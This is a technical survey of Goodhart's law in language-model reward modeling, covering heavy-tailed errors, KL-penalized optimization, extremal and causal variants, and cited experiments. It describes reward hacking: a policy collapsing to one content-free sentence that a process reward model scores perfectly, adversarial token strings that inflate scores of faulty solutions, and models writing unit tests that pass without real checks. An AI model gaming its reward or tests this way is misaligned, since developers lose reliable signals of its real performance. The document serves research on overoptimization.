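A trained reward model normally gives the same response the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce the error. The error is noise only in the sense that the designer can't predict which scores it will inflate. An error that raises the scores of all responses to a prompt equally does no harm, because it doesn't change which response scores highest.

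One source of noise is disagreement among the people who supply the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response with a one-point lead loses 27% of comparisons. The rate of disagreement shows how close two responses are, but measuring it takes many comparisons. If 25 people compared the same two responses, the estimate of a one-point lead would typically be off by about 0.45 points. With fewer judgements of each pair, the reward model has to pool information from similar responses.

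Careless mistakes instead shrink the measured lead of one response over another. If annotators press the wrong button one time in ten, a two-point lead will look like a lead of about 1.4 points, even with unlimited data. The better response still comes out ahead, so random slips would not by themselves cause best-of-n to choose badly, but a developer needs more comparisons to reach the same precision.

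Gao and colleagues removed disagreement from their experiments by having their stand-in for human judges always prefer the response it scored higher. Any regressional shortfall in these runs must therefore have come from other sources, such as limited data or the small size of the networks. When they instead drew the labels at random, the results were noisier. A reward model trained on the same number of human choices would probably have a larger error.

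The amount of data made a large difference even with these clean labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Gao and colleagues measured this by the loss on held-out comparisons, which is 0.693 for a model that always gives even odds. New comparisons helped much more than further training on old ones. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the loss down to 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 brought it to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons brought it to 0.655.

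Randomness in training adds further error. Two reward models that start from different random weights, or train on the same comparisons in a different order, will score some responses differently. Averaging the scores of an ensemble of several such models reduces the part of the error that differs between them.

Combining several reward models does not correct mistakes that they all learned from the same labels. Gao and colleagues mention labellers who choose options that only appear to match their intent, as when a robot hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. With more labels of this kind, a reward model would learn the mistake more accurately, so the error would not average out as noise does.

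## When the error has heavy tails

When noise is normally distributed, large errors are so rare that a higher proxy score always goes with a higher average value of the goal. If large errors are common enough, an extremely high score is almost entirely error, and selecting for it gains nothing.

### What an extreme score implies about the goal

Suppose every response is either good (G = 1) or bad (G = 0), and the error has the same distribution for both. A good response scores m if its error is m − 1, and a bad one scores m if its error is m. If f(x) is the density of the error, meaning the relative probability of an error of size x, then a good response is f(m − 1)/f(m) times as likely as a bad one to score m. The table gives this ratio for a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, an exponential error with density e^−x, and a power-law error with density proportional to x^−2.5.

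| Score m | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 13,000 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 | more than 10^43 | 2.7 | 1.025 |

If half of all responses are good and the error follows the power law, 73% of responses that score 3 are good, but only 50.6% of those that score 100 are. An error of 100 is almost as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 barely separates good responses from bad ones. With exponential error, the share of good responses is 73% at any score above 1. With normal error, it approaches 100% as the score rises, but the highest of N scores grows only in proportion to √(log N), as *Whether or Where?* (2026) shows in its analysis of best-of-N for this two-valued goal.

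Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa explain the difference in a 2023 blog post, *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, by asking how a sum of two independent quantities is most likely to become large. A normal variable that is at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above it. One huge value is therefore much rarer than two moderately large ones, so a high proxy score usually combines a moderately high goal value with a moderately large error. With power-law tails, a high score usually comes from one huge value, which can be either the goal or the error but is nearly always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

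A distribution is heavy-tailed if, for every positive t, e^(tx) times the probability of exceeding x grows without limit as x increases. Power laws and log-normal distributions meet this definition. The exponential distribution is on the boundary and counts as light-tailed.

### A goal between 0 and 1

El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out several cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In the simplest, the goal is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its average without selection is 0.5. The error is independent of the goal and has the exponential density λe^−λx. Once the threshold for the proxy reaches 1, the average goal among the outcomes kept stays at

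e^λ/(e^λ − 1) − 1/λ.

Past a certain point, selecting harder neither raises nor lowers the goal. With λ = 10, the average error is 0.1 and the goal levels off at 0.90 once the designer keeps only the top 10%. With λ = 1, it levels off at 0.58 once the designer keeps only the top 63%.

The results are worse when the error follows a power law. Suppose the density is proportional to x^−3.5 for errors x of at least 0.1. The goal and the proxy then have a correlation of 0.89.

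| Outcomes kept | Average goal |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 |
| Top 0.14% | 0.64 |
| Top 0.001% | 0.52 |

Moderate selection achieves most of the possible improvement, but hard selection loses nearly all of it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also show that the correlation between goal and score becomes negative among the highest-scoring outcomes. An outcome with a low goal value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and a power-law error that exceeds a higher value tends to exceed it by more. In this example, among outcomes that score above 10, the average score is 16.7 when G = 0 and 16.0 when G = 1.

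As a rule of thumb, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of outcomes, where ρ is the correlation between goal and proxy. At a correlation of 0.9 this is about half, which is too cautious for either of these examples. The goal peaks at about the top 10% in the power-law example, which has almost the same correlation, and at about the top 14% with exponential error and a correlation of 0.9. The paper's figures for the exponential case differ because its conversion from λ to a noise ratio appears to take the variance of G as 1, when it is 1/12.

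If the goal follows a power law too, its correlation with the proxy among the top outcomes depends on which tail is heavier. The correlation approaches 1 if the goal has the heavier tail and becomes negative if the error does, although it may take extreme selection to turn negative. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, the harm begins only when the designer keeps about one outcome in four million.

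### General conditions for selection

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves two general results about keeping every outcome whose proxy exceeds a threshold. Both assume that the error is independent of the goal.

In the heavy-tailed result, the average goal among the outcomes kept approaches its average over all outcomes as the threshold t rises. The goal must have a finite average and a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t. The error must be subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed. Subexponential means that the sum of two independent errors is about twice as likely as a single error to exceed a very high value.

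In the light-tailed result, the average goal grows without limit. The goal must have a finite average and no upper bound, but it may have any kind of tail. The error's chance of exceeding t + 1, divided by its chance of exceeding t, must go to zero as t grows. A normal error meets this condition, but an exponential one does not.

In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical calculations for a log-normal error, the average goal rose, fell and then rose again, but they weren't sure whether to trust the calculations. The heavy-tailed result implies that even if the second rise is real, the average goal must eventually return to 0.5, because log-normal errors are subexponential and the goal in their calculations is bounded.

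If the error is independent of the goal, selecting for a high proxy score can't do worse on average than choosing at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, the technical appendix to Thomas and Kwa's post, gives a short proof. Among outcomes with the same error, requiring a high proxy score removes only those with the lowest goal values, so the average goal value cannot fall. Since this holds for every value of the error, it holds overall. If selection by score brings the average goal value below the base policy's, the error must depend on the goal.

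### A high proxy at almost no KL divergence

Heavy tails have a more surprising effect in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty than they do when a threshold is applied. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the base policy's proxy scores are heavy-tailed with a finite average, another policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy score while its KL divergence from the base policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

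Suppose that the base policy scores above x with probability 1/x², so it scores above a million once in a trillion responses. A new policy produces such responses once in 100,000 and otherwise behaves like the base policy. This raises the average score by at least 10, since 1/100,000 of a million is 10. The KL divergence is only about 0.00015 nats, because it is an average over the new policy's responses and very few of them are unusual. If the base scores had an exponential tail e^−x, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. If they followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the divergence would be about five million nats.

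The theorem applies to language models because appending a given token always yields the same text and the score depends only on the finished text. The theorem doesn't assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the goal is light-tailed, its average can change only slightly when the KL divergence is small. The proxy's average can therefore grow without limit while the goal's average stays close to the base policy's, which Kwa and colleagues call catastrophic Goodhart. The standard objective then has no maximum, however large the penalty β per nat of KL divergence, because the weights e^(r/β) that define the optimal policy add up to infinity.

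Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal has no upper bound, the average goal grows without limit as β approaches zero. (Their formal statement omits independence, but they later say it is needed.) When the optimal policy exists, this happens because the policy multiplies the probability of each response by e^((G + ξ)/β), which equals e^(G/β) times e^(ξ/β). Since the error is independent, the second factor has no effect on the distribution of the goal, and the average goal is as high as if the developer had optimized G directly at the same β. For small β, however, the policy exists only if the tails are lighter than any exponential, which is a stronger condition than the one in the theorem.

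The heavy-tailed theorem proves that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the proxy and the KL divergence would both grow, which might let the goal improve too. They worry more about developers holding the KL divergence fixed. A policy could then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme, while giving up some quality in its ordinary responses to keep the KL divergence constant. A bounded reward prevents the proxy from growing without limit.

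In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace KL with Rényi divergence, which penalizes large changes in probability more heavily. In the power-law example, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is 4.6 nats, while the KL divergence is 0.00015 nats. They prove that a limit on the Rényi divergence also limits the average proxy score for tails of the form exp(−x^θ), which are heavy if θ is below 1. Their theorem doesn't cover power laws or guarantee any improvement in the goal.

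Zhang and colleagues also show that best-of-n avoids this runaway growth of the proxy under the same tails. Best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely as it was before selection, so a few thousand draws can't make a one-in-a-trillion response common. But the goal can still fall back to its base average as n grows.

### Measurements of reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores for random tokens were roughly normally distributed, as were Starling's for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it wasn't clear from the plots whether the tail met the technical definition of heavy.

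Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so Kwa and colleagues also used an algorithm to search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. Llama was extremely unlikely to produce the sequences it found, and they scored only modestly higher than usual. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. Best-of-n would need about 1.7 million draws to get that far from Llama.

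This is limited evidence against heavy tails in these two models. A sample of 16,000 gives almost no information about events rarer than one in 16,000, and the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. Kwa and colleagues also measured the proxy rather than the error. A light-tailed proxy suggests a light-tailed error, but a heavy-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out.

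More recently, Zhang and colleagues also write that common open reward models often appear approximately light-tailed on prompts like those in their training data. To study heavy tails in training, the researchers had to create them by altering the rewards or attacking the reward model.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know the tail of the error in advance, because that would require a mathematical definition of the goal. They conclude that further optimization of general-purpose AI will plausibly reduce how well the goal is met by default. Their first claim is sound for the rarest errors, which no practical sample would contain. Their conclusion is much less secure, because the theorems show what follows from particular tails without establishing which tails are typical.

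### Errors that depend on the goal

Light-tailed, independent errors can't explain why the goal fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depended on the goal, because responses that exploit the reward model also tend to be bad. They acknowledge that the reward models in those experiments may instead have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

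Independence is doubtful in general. Thomas and Kwa expect elaborate plans to have both more variable consequences and larger errors in their evaluation. A review of their post calls independence implausible because a proxy usually works in the ordinary cases it was chosen for and may be unrelated to the goal elsewhere. For instance, an expert may judge ordinary research proposals well but be misled by one that contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer does not expect such an error to behave like random noise.

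Assuming instead that the error averages zero at every value of the goal is not enough. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal follows a standard normal distribution, and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when the goal is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. An outcome almost always needs a large error to reach a very high score, and only outcomes with goals between −1 and 1 have any error. Kwa and colleagues write that the average goal tends to 0 as the score threshold rises. It should tend to 1, because among the outcomes with normal error, those with goals near 1 are the most likely to reach a high score. Their main point still holds, since the average goal stops growing even though the error is unbiased and light-tailed.

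The best evidence on this kind of dependence comes from problems with checkable answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six reward models to score 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had more variable scores. If both groups' scores are normal, the more variable group eventually supplies nearly all the top scores. The accuracy of best-of-n then rises at first and later falls towards zero. The highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

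n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 · (difference in standard deviations)²)).

If correct responses score one point higher on average than incorrect ones, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct and 1.25 for incorrect responses, this happens at about 3,000 draws. Raising the standard deviation for incorrect responses to 1.5 lowers the number to about 7. The earlier result that selection never hurts when goal and proxy are jointly normal and positively correlated doesn't apply here, because each response is either correct or incorrect, so the goal isn't normally distributed.

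Yano and colleagues found that accuracy fell with more draws in some of their real data. Heavy tails look less important in their results than in the theorems, since a modest difference in variance is enough to cause harm. But they studied only problems with definite answers, and a group with larger variance among 10,000 responses won't necessarily dominate at far more extreme scores.

### How bad it can get

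If the error can depend on the goal, the damage can be unlimited. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the goal is never above zero and the error has an average of zero and the same variance for every value of the goal, so checking the average and variance would not reveal the danger. Only the shape of the error's distribution changes. Its density falls roughly as x^−5 when the goal is 0 and as x^−4.1 when the goal is −9, so the worst outcomes have the heaviest tails. As the threshold rises, these outcomes make up a growing share of the highest scores, and the average goal falls without limit.

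Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a milder case, with an exponentially distributed goal and a power-law error that tends to be largest when the goal is near zero. Selection drives the average goal down to zero, its minimum. They find that, at a given threshold, the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. This seems to reverse the usual lesson, but it happens because the same threshold is a stricter test when the tail is lighter. If the designer keeps a fixed fraction of outcomes, the difference disappears. Among the 1% with the largest errors, the average goal is 0.01 whatever the shape of the tail.

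El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system that changes its user's taste. Each algorithm recommends 100 items one at a time, adjusting its recommendations according to whether the user asks for more or less of some quality. The user's taste drifts towards what they have already seen. The proxy is a prediction of the user's satisfaction that underestimates this drift. Across 100,000 algorithms that differ only in how far they adjust each recommendation, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The highest goal value was 56,539, but the algorithm with the highest proxy score had a goal value of 986.

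The authors don't consider this compelling evidence that the law applies in practice. The heavy tail in the simulation may also come from their formula for satisfaction, which gives up to 100,000 points for a single item that exactly matches the user's current taste. This is more than the best algorithm's total for all its items, so a few near-perfect matches could decide the ranking even if the user's taste never changed.

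### Weak, strong, benign and catastrophic

These papers use the same labels for different things. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the effect weak if the correlation between proxy and goal among the top outcomes is near zero, and strong if it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi look mainly at the goal itself. They call the effect benign if the goal still reaches its maximum even though the correlation vanishes, weak if the goal stays below its maximum, and strong if the goal falls to its minimum. Kwa and colleagues call the effect catastrophic if the goal ends up no better than without optimization, while Maier and colleagues use that word only if the goal falls without limit.

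The table applies these definitions to the cases above.

| Case | What happens to the goal under hard selection | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Normal goal, independent normal error | Rises without limit | Weak (El-Mhamdi and Hoang); benign (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
| Goal between 0 and 1, independent exponential error | Levels off below its maximum | Weak (both) |
| Goal between 0 and 1, independent power-law error | Rises, then returns to its unselected average | Strong (El-Mhamdi and Hoang); weak (Majka and El-Mhamdi); catastrophic (Kwa and colleagues) |
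| Exponential goal, power-law error largest when the goal is low | Falls to its minimum, zero | Strong (Majka and El-Mhamdi) |
| Error with the heaviest tail at the worst outcomes | Falls without limit | Infinite (El-Mhamdi and Hoang); strong (Majka and El-Mhamdi); catastrophic (Maier and colleagues) |

The case of a goal between 0 and 1 with an independent power-law error is thus called weak, strong or catastrophic, depending on the paper. Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimization was wasted, while Maier and colleagues use it to mean that it would have been far better not to optimize at all.

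## Extremal Goodhart: leaving the range where the proxy was learned

In the models so far, the goal and the error had known distributions. A designer usually knows only that a proxy worked in ordinary cases, but she applies it to whatever cases optimization produces. The proxy can fail in those cases because her model was too simple, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, or because the system follows different rules there, which they call change in regime.

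### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose a response's quality depends only on its length L, in hundreds of words, and equals L − L²/20. Quality then rises to 5 at L = 10 and falls back to 0 at L = 20. The designer has seen only responses with lengths between 0 and 4, spread evenly over that range, and she fits a straight line to their quality. The line with the smallest average squared error is about

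0.8L + 0.13.

Between 0 and 4, this line is never off by more than 0.14. Further out it fails badly.

| Length L | Predicted quality | Actual quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 8.1 | 5.0 |
| 15 | 12.1 | 3.8 |
| 20 | 16.1 | 0 |

This is model insufficiency. Manheim and Garrabrant give a similar example from machine learning, in which someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the observed data, and selection then moves to a region where those terms matter. In the designer's case, quality keeps rising until responses are two and a half times as long as any she has seen, so when she first goes beyond that range, the results will seem to confirm that longer is better.

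She could detect the curve with more data. If the noise in each quality rating has a standard deviation of 1, she needs about 1,100 responses before her estimate of the curvature is typically twice its standard error. If the lengths had run from 0 to 8, she would have needed only about 70.

She could also allow for curvature without having seen any. Suppose her data are too noisy to reveal a squared term, and she gives its coefficient a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/20. Her prediction is then uncertain by about 0.13 at L = 4 and by about 16 at L = 20, which should stop her from choosing L = 20 with any confidence. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this Bayesian approach works in principle, but they doubt that a prior can anticipate the problems with proposals optimized to score well under that prior. They think human judgement would be just as untrustworthy there, so the problem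 would remain even if an AI system judged values exactly as a human does.

### A gauge beyond its limit

For a change in regime, Manheim and Garrabrant give this model:

G = M + x if M ≤ a, and G = M + y if M > a.

Observations at or below a can reveal x, but they contain no information about y. So a better model of the same data would not help here, though it would in the length example.

One of their examples is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than it was built for. Predictions of wind damage based on its readings will be good up to that speed and too low beyond it. In another example, the instrument works, but the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the atmospheric boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, so a rule learned near the ground stops working higher up.

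The new regime can be better than the old one. For a company looking for windy places, the windiest ones would be even windier than their gauge readings indicate, because y is greater than x there. Even when y is less than x, further optimization can recover the loss in this model. With a = 3, x = 0 and y = −5, the goal falls from 3 to −2 as the proxy passes 3, then rises back to 3 when the proxy reaches 8. The goal would keep falling only if its slope changed as well as its level, and the simple model changes only the level.

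### A boundary on what is possible

Garrabrant's 2017 post has an example in which the limits of what is possible cause the failure. The proxy M and the goal G each follow a standard normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.8, but only points within a distance of 4 from the origin can exist (M² + G² < 16). This limit removes only about 0.3% of the points and lowers the correlation from 0.80 to 0.79, so someone studying a sample would hardly notice it.

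| Proxy | Goal predicted by the trend | Highest possible goal | Average goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.60 | 3.46 | 1.60 |
| 2.9 | 2.32 | 2.76 | 2.08 |
| 3.5 | 2.80 | 1.94 | 1.67 |
| 3.9 | 3.12 | 0.89 | 0.75 |

At a proxy value of 3.9, M² is 15.21, which leaves less than 0.79 for G². The goal therefore cannot exceed about 0.9, although the correlation predicts 3.1. As the proxy approaches 4, the goal must approach 0. Similarly, a team with a fixed time budget that spends all of it on what the proxy measures has none left for anything else.

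It takes a lot of selection to get that far. The average goal peaks at a proxy value of about 2.9. One point in 1,200 exceeds that value, but only about one in two billion exceeds 3.9. Best-of-n with 100,000 draws would still give an average goal of roughly 1.7. The boundary matters more for a method that can construct extreme cases instead of relying on random draws.

As with the basketball scout, selection alone is enough to cause the failure, without an intervention or an adversary. Noise isn't needed either, since quality in the length example is an exact function of length. The circle example does include a regressional effect, which accounts for the drop from 3.9 to 3.1 at a proxy value of 3.9. The boundary accounts for the rest of the drop, to 0.75.

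### A rare output with the highest score

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an even smaller example, in which a language model can produce only three outputs.

| Output | Probability under the base policy | Quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy score is 60% quality and 40% a feature irrelevant to quality. C has much more of that feature than A or B, so it gets the highest score even though it is the worst output. Because C is rare under the base policy, the score still has a correlation of 0.88 with quality there.

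Gans uses the example to study reinforcement learning. As the KL penalty shrinks, the optimal policy produces C almost every time, and average quality falls from 0.743 to 0.4. The same numbers show what happens under best-of-n. C wins if it appears at all, which has probability 1 − 0.98^n. B wins only if all n draws are B, which has probability 0.49^n. Otherwise A wins. The expected quality is therefore

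0.4 + 0.5 · 0.98^n − 0.3 · 0.49^n.

This is 0.74 for a single draw and peaks at 0.84 with four draws, because more draws make it likely that at least one of them is A. With 19 draws it is slightly lower than with one, and with 100 it is 0.47. Meanwhile the average proxy score rises from 0.55 to 0.64. Gans otherwise recommends keeping a model general and applying preferences afterwards, for instance by best-of-n, if the objectives may change, but this flexibility does not protect against a faulty score.

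The example also shows why a reward model's test results can mislead. Developers often measure how frequently a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. For two different outputs from the base policy, the score ranks them correctly 92% of the time, since it errs only when one of them is C. For two different outputs from the best-of-4 policy, it ranks them correctly only 41% of the time, even though quality peaks at that policy. With 100 draws, almost all outputs are A or C, and the score always ranks that pair incorrectly.

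### Why more comparisons from the base policy are not enough

Reward models for language models usually learn from comparisons between responses that the base policy wrote. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that even an unlimited number of such comparisons may not be enough. They assume that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly, so training can only find the best approximation for responses the base policy tends to write. Once reinforcement learning has changed the policy, a different approximation would be better, but the reward model does not change.

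The straight line from the length example behaves this way. With unlimited data on lengths from 0 to 4, the best line still has a slope of 0.8. For lengths from 8 to 12, the best line is flat, at a quality of about 4.9. A policy that has reached those lengths still gains 0.8 proxy points for every extra hundred words, even though the extra words add no quality on average. If the designer had fitted a quadratic curve instead, unlimited data from either range would have given her the right answer, and the shift would have done no harm.

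Ackermann and colleagues correct for the shift by giving more weight to the original comparisons that the current policy is more likely to produce. For each response in a pair, they divide its probability under the current policy by its probability under the base policy, and the weight is the product of the two ratios. If both responses are 1,000 times as likely under the current policy, the comparison counts a million times as much as one whose probability hasn't changed. A handful of comparisons can then dominate the training, and the paper's proven bound on the estimation error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

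They report that the correction led to better final policies than standard training on a summarization task and a chatbot task. Because the correction uses no new labels, the improvement suggests that the overoptimization came partly from the shift itself, not only from a shortage of labels. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) supports the same conclusion. In that experiment, repeatedly adapting the reward model to unlabelled responses from the current policy made the true reward rise faster during training. Collecting new human comparisons would address the shift more directly but cost more.

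### Process reward models under training

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which in principle makes it harder for a wrong answer to score well. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult school competition, using a process reward model's score as the only reward. They ran the experiment with two open reward models, one from Skywork with 1.5 billion parameters and one from Alibaba's Qwen team with 7 billion, and tracked how often the answers were correct.

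With the Skywork model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had collapsed to outputting only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

The Qwen model learned to find the first wrong step in a solution, and Tiwari and colleagues used the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. Among genuine attempts at a problem, a solution with no wrong step is normally correct, so the score is reasonable there. Training moved the policy to responses that don't attempt the problem. A sentence with no mathematics contains no wrong step, so the rule no longer holds for these responses, which is close to a change in regime.

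The Skywork result better matches Demski and Garrabrant's warning that a proxy can look sound until optimization becomes strong. When Tiwari and colleagues rephrased ordinary solutions without changing the mathematics, the score from a 7-billion-parameter Skywork model fell by only 0.02 on average. They later rephrased solutions that the policy trained against the smaller Skywork model had written for problems from the 2025 competition, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained policy scored 0.246, so rephrasing removed 43% of the gain from training, which they attribute to style. The comparison is imperfect because the two tests used Skywork models of different sizes, but a developer who had run only the first test would have concluded that style had little effect on the score.

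Tiwari and colleagues call the other 57% a content component. Accuracy on the training problems stayed close to zero, so this component doesn't show that the mathematics got much better. Such a small language model had little accuracy to lose on problems this hard. The runs are therefore good evidence that the proxy can rise without the goal improving, but weaker evidence that optimizing the proxy makes the goal worse.

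The researchers also searched for strings of 100 tokens that would raise the scores of faulty solutions. The string they found for the small Skywork model raised the average score of eight faulty solutions that they hadn't used in the search from 0.305 to 0.924. For the larger Skywork model the average rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and for Qwen it fell from 0.287 to 0.245. Qwen withstood this attack but had given a perfect score to a sentence with no content. Because a reward model can be robust to one kind of unfamiliar text and fail completely on another, it is hard to certify by testing that a model is robust.

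### A reward model that held up

A proxy doesn't always fail outside the data it was learned from. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, trained a language model with 1.7 billion parameters on competition mathematics. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, made without access to the correct answer. They had adjusted these probabilities using 1,024 labelled responses from other language models, then left the reward model unchanged during training.

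Accuracy on a test set of 500 problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% after 100 training steps. Training on the correct answers gave 76.9%, and training on random rewards gave an insignificant gain of 0.65 points. The gap between average reward and true accuracy remained stable over the 25,600 responses the policy generated during training, so there was no sign of overoptimization.

The conditions were favourable, since the reward model was about 15 times the size of the policy, the run lasted only 100 steps, and the researchers work for the company that built the reward model. The reward did worse in a second experiment, which used only the 1,758 training problems that the base policy mostly failed. There the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. The policy still improved, reaching 74.1% on the test set. Training on the correct answers gave 75.3%, but the difference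 was not statistically significant.

### Is failed extrapolation Goodhart's law?

Garrabrant's post illustrates the extremal variant with sugar. Humans evolved to like it when it was scarce and a good sign of nutrition, and then learned to obtain far too much of it. One reader objected that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data isn't Goodhart's law. The reader would use the name only when the proxy or the goal stays within its familiar range while the two diverge, as when artificial sweeteners provide sweetness without calories.

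Garrabrant agreed that not every mismatch between training data and later use is an example of the law. In his view, a mismatch counts if someone has optimized for the proxy and pushed it so high that the new cases are unfamiliar. The optimization has then caused the proxy to fail.

This test is workable. Suppose customers start asking for 2,000-word essays. The straight line will badly overestimate the quality of those essays, but this is ordinary extrapolation error because the customers' requests caused the shift. If a policy writes 2,000 words in answer to a simple question because the line gives longer answers higher scores, the same error is extremal Goodhart. The one-sentence answers in the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues pass the test because training against the score produced them.

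The overconfidence that Agnihotri and Kapoor found on hard problems does not pass the test, because the researchers chose those problems themselves. The overconfidence may not even require a shift. The base policy usually fails these problems, so the goal value is low. An imperfect score tends to be too high in such cases for the same reason that it is too high for the winner of best-of-n.

The reader's narrower definition also covers more of the extremal variant than the objection suggests. In Gans's example, output C scores only 0.02 higher than output A, and the base policy already produces C 2% of the time. Under optimization, both the score and the quality stay within the range that a large sample from the base policy would include. But C becomes common, and the proxy's good record depended on C being rare.

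## Causal Goodhart: changing the proxy without changing the goal

A proxy can fail at ordinary values if someone changes it directly. Long answers may be better than short ones on average, but adding words to a short answer won't necessarily improve it. Whether it does depends on why length and quality are correlated, which can't be inferred from the correlation alone.

### Observing a length and setting it

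A causal diagram joins variables with arrows that point from cause to effect. Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* uses a version in which each variable's value is a function of the variables with arrows into it, plus a random component of its own. Setting a variable means overriding that function and choosing the value from outside. In the diagram, this deletes every arrow that points into the variable and leaves the arrows that point from it to other variables.

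Gao and colleagues suggest that length might correlate with quality because informativeness increases both. Let X be a response's informativeness, L = X + e₁ its length and Q = X + e₂ its quality, where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The causal diagram is L ← X → Q, so neither length nor quality affects the other.

The covariance of L and Q is 1 and the variance of L is 2, so among naturally occurring responses

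E[Q | L = l] = l/2.

Padding a response to length l leaves X and e₂ as they were, so

E[Q | do(L = l)] = 0.

A response that is naturally 4 units longer than average has an expected quality of 2. If someone pads an arbitrary response to the same length, its expected quality is 0.

The table compares four ways to reach an average length of 3.55, which is what the longest of 100 natural responses averages.

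| What the designer does | Average quality | Correlation of length and quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the longest of 100 responses | 1.77 | 0.24 |
| Makes every response more informative by 3.55 | 3.55 | 0.50 |
| Gives every response an informativeness of exactly 3.55 | 3.55 | 0 |
| Adds 3.55 units of padding to every response | 0 | 0.50 |

The correlation between length and quality is a poor guide to what went wrong. Uniform padding doesn't improve quality, but it leaves the correlation unchanged because it adds the same amount to every length. It also makes the original forecast of quality from length wrong, since a response of length l now has an expected quality of (l − 3.55)/2. Selecting longer responses improves quality fairly well, yet it lowers the correlation by narrowing the range of lengths.

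Gao and colleagues call causal Goodhart a generalization of the regressional variant, and write that selecting on length in such a case gives longer answers without raising quality. In this model, selecting longer answers does raise quality, by half a unit for every unit of length, while padding answers only makes them longer.

### Where the designer intervenes

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three causal subtypes by which variable the regulator sets.

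In a shared-cause intervention, she sets X itself, as in the third row of the table. X still affects both the metric and the goal, but it no longer varies, so nothing makes the two move together. Setting X improves the goal but makes the metric useless for further selection. Picking the longest of 100 such responses would add 2.51 to the length and nothing to the quality. In a similar example, Manheim and Garrabrant expect scores on two tests to become less correlated after a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills. This happens only if the training evens out differences between students. If it raised everyone's skill by the same amount, as in the second row, the correlation would stay the same.

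The name "causal Goodhart" can be confusing, because a metric and a goal can share a cause even when no one intervenes on it. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) gives the example of unit tests, small programs that check whether code works. Careful development produces both good tests and correct code, but a language model told to add tests can write ones that pass without taking that care. Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme classes this as metric manipulation, because the model acts on the tests rather than on their cause.

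An intermediary intervention changes a variable on the causal path from the goal to the metric. Suppose the goal is to cure an infection that causes a fever, and the metric is a thermometer reading. A drug that only lowers the fever breaks the causal link between the infection and the patient's temperature. The reading returns to normal while the infection continues, and later readings give no information about the infection. If the causal path ran from the metric to the goal instead, setting the intermediary variable would change the goal but not the metric.

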